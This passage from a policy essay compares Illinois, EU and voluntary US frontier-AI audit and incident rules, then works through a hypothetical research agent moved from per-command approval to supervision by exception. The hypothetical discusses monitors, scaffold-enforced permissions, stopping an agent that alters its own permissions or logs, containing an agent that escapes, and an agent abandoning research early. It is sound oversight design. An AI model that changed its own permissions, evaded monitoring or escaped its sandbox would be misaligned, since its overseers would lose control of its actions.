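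Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties and adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

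Neither law requires a capability test before it applies. Illinois defines a "very large" model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU sets extra duties for models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The amount of computing is a rough guide to capability, but a developer can count it without arguing over a test result.

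The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the audit in its engrossed text, the version that one chamber passes to the other. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material if it explains why.

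The auditor checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself. The framework has to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, but the bill doesn't say where the thresholds should lie. A company with weak thresholds could follow its framework perfectly and receive a good report, which would give false assurance. Bousetouane describes a similar danger inside companies, where compliance can look complete on paper while nobody controls the agent.

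A stricter law would have to specify the safeguards, and it might lock in the wrong design. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Illinois avoids this problem by letting developers revise their frameworks, but that makes the audit weaker. The weaker audit matters less if outsiders read the frameworks as well as the audits, because they can then at least see when a threshold is weak.

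The law's definition of a reportable incident also leaves gaps. Most of its categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, which the bill defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in losses. If an agent broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, the incident might not qualify. European law may have a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that such incidents don't go unreported.

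The accord is the weakest of the three because it is voluntary and sets no standard for the audits. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team and the auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards are set.

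Industry groups object that state laws will hurt small developers. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois that the costs of conflicting laws are "going to hurt startups", CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports. The Illinois audit is a poor example because it exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that builds an agent on somebody else's model usually trains nothing near the computing threshold. The objection is stronger when applied to all the state laws on chatbots, age checks and other uses together. The association estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's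 own assumptions.

Congress could still change the Illinois requirement before the first audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including auditing. A revised outline from 19 November would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sponsors had not released the full text by the end of November, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" at a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

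### A research agent that stops asking for approval

Suppose a laboratory has a research agent that reads papers, writes code and runs experiments. A researcher has approved each of its commands for three weeks, 6,000 in all, and none was harmful. Approving 400 commands a day at half a minute each takes the researcher more than three hours. The laboratory wants to move to supervision by exception, in which the agent works alone and a person decides only certain cases.

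The model and its tools stay the same, so the agent's capability level doesn't change. When the laboratory removes its main safeguard, a rule triggered by capability alone would impose no new requirements, but a rule based on autonomy would apply at once.

Three weeks without a harmful command is also weaker evidence than it seems. At 400 commands a day, the agent would run 6,000 in three working weeks. If one in 2,000 were harmful, an average of one a week, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. This assumes that the commands are independent and that the researcher would have spotted a harmful one, which is doubtful after the first few thousand.

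The laboratory could start with a list like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read papers, or run code in a sealed environment within a budget | The agent |
| Install outside software | A monitor, which passes doubtful cases to a person |
| Delete data, send anything outside the laboratory, or spend over the budget | A person |
| Change its own permissions or logs | Nobody: the software refuses |

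The scaffold has to enforce the list. If the agent decides what counts as an exception, the researcher will hear only about the problems the agent recognises.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument supports this arrangement as long as the environment stays sealed and the researcher can stop the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument favors more work on limiting the damage the agent could do if it got out, so the laboratory should keep backups beyond its reach and secure the other computers on its network. The laboratory can easily follow both until the researcher wants to give the agent open internet access, which would save time but mean the environment was no longer sealed. A separate program that downloads files from approved sites would provide most of the benefit, and the agent could ask for anything else.

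If the laboratory belongs to a company that SB 315 covers, an auditor will eventually check whether the company followed its own framework for using models internally. A university laboratory that rents a commercial model would not be audited this way, even if its agent were identical. The university laboratory would have to arrange its own outside check, perhaps by asking another research group to plant harmful commands and count how many the safeguards stop.

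The list would not catch bad research, because an agent can give up on its ideas too early, as one did in Kirgis and colleagues' study, without issuing any harmful commands. The researcher should therefore review the plan each morning and read 20 randomly chosen commands from the previous day, which would take about ten minutes. When the laboratory changes the model, the researcher should go back to approving every command until the new version has passed the same tests.
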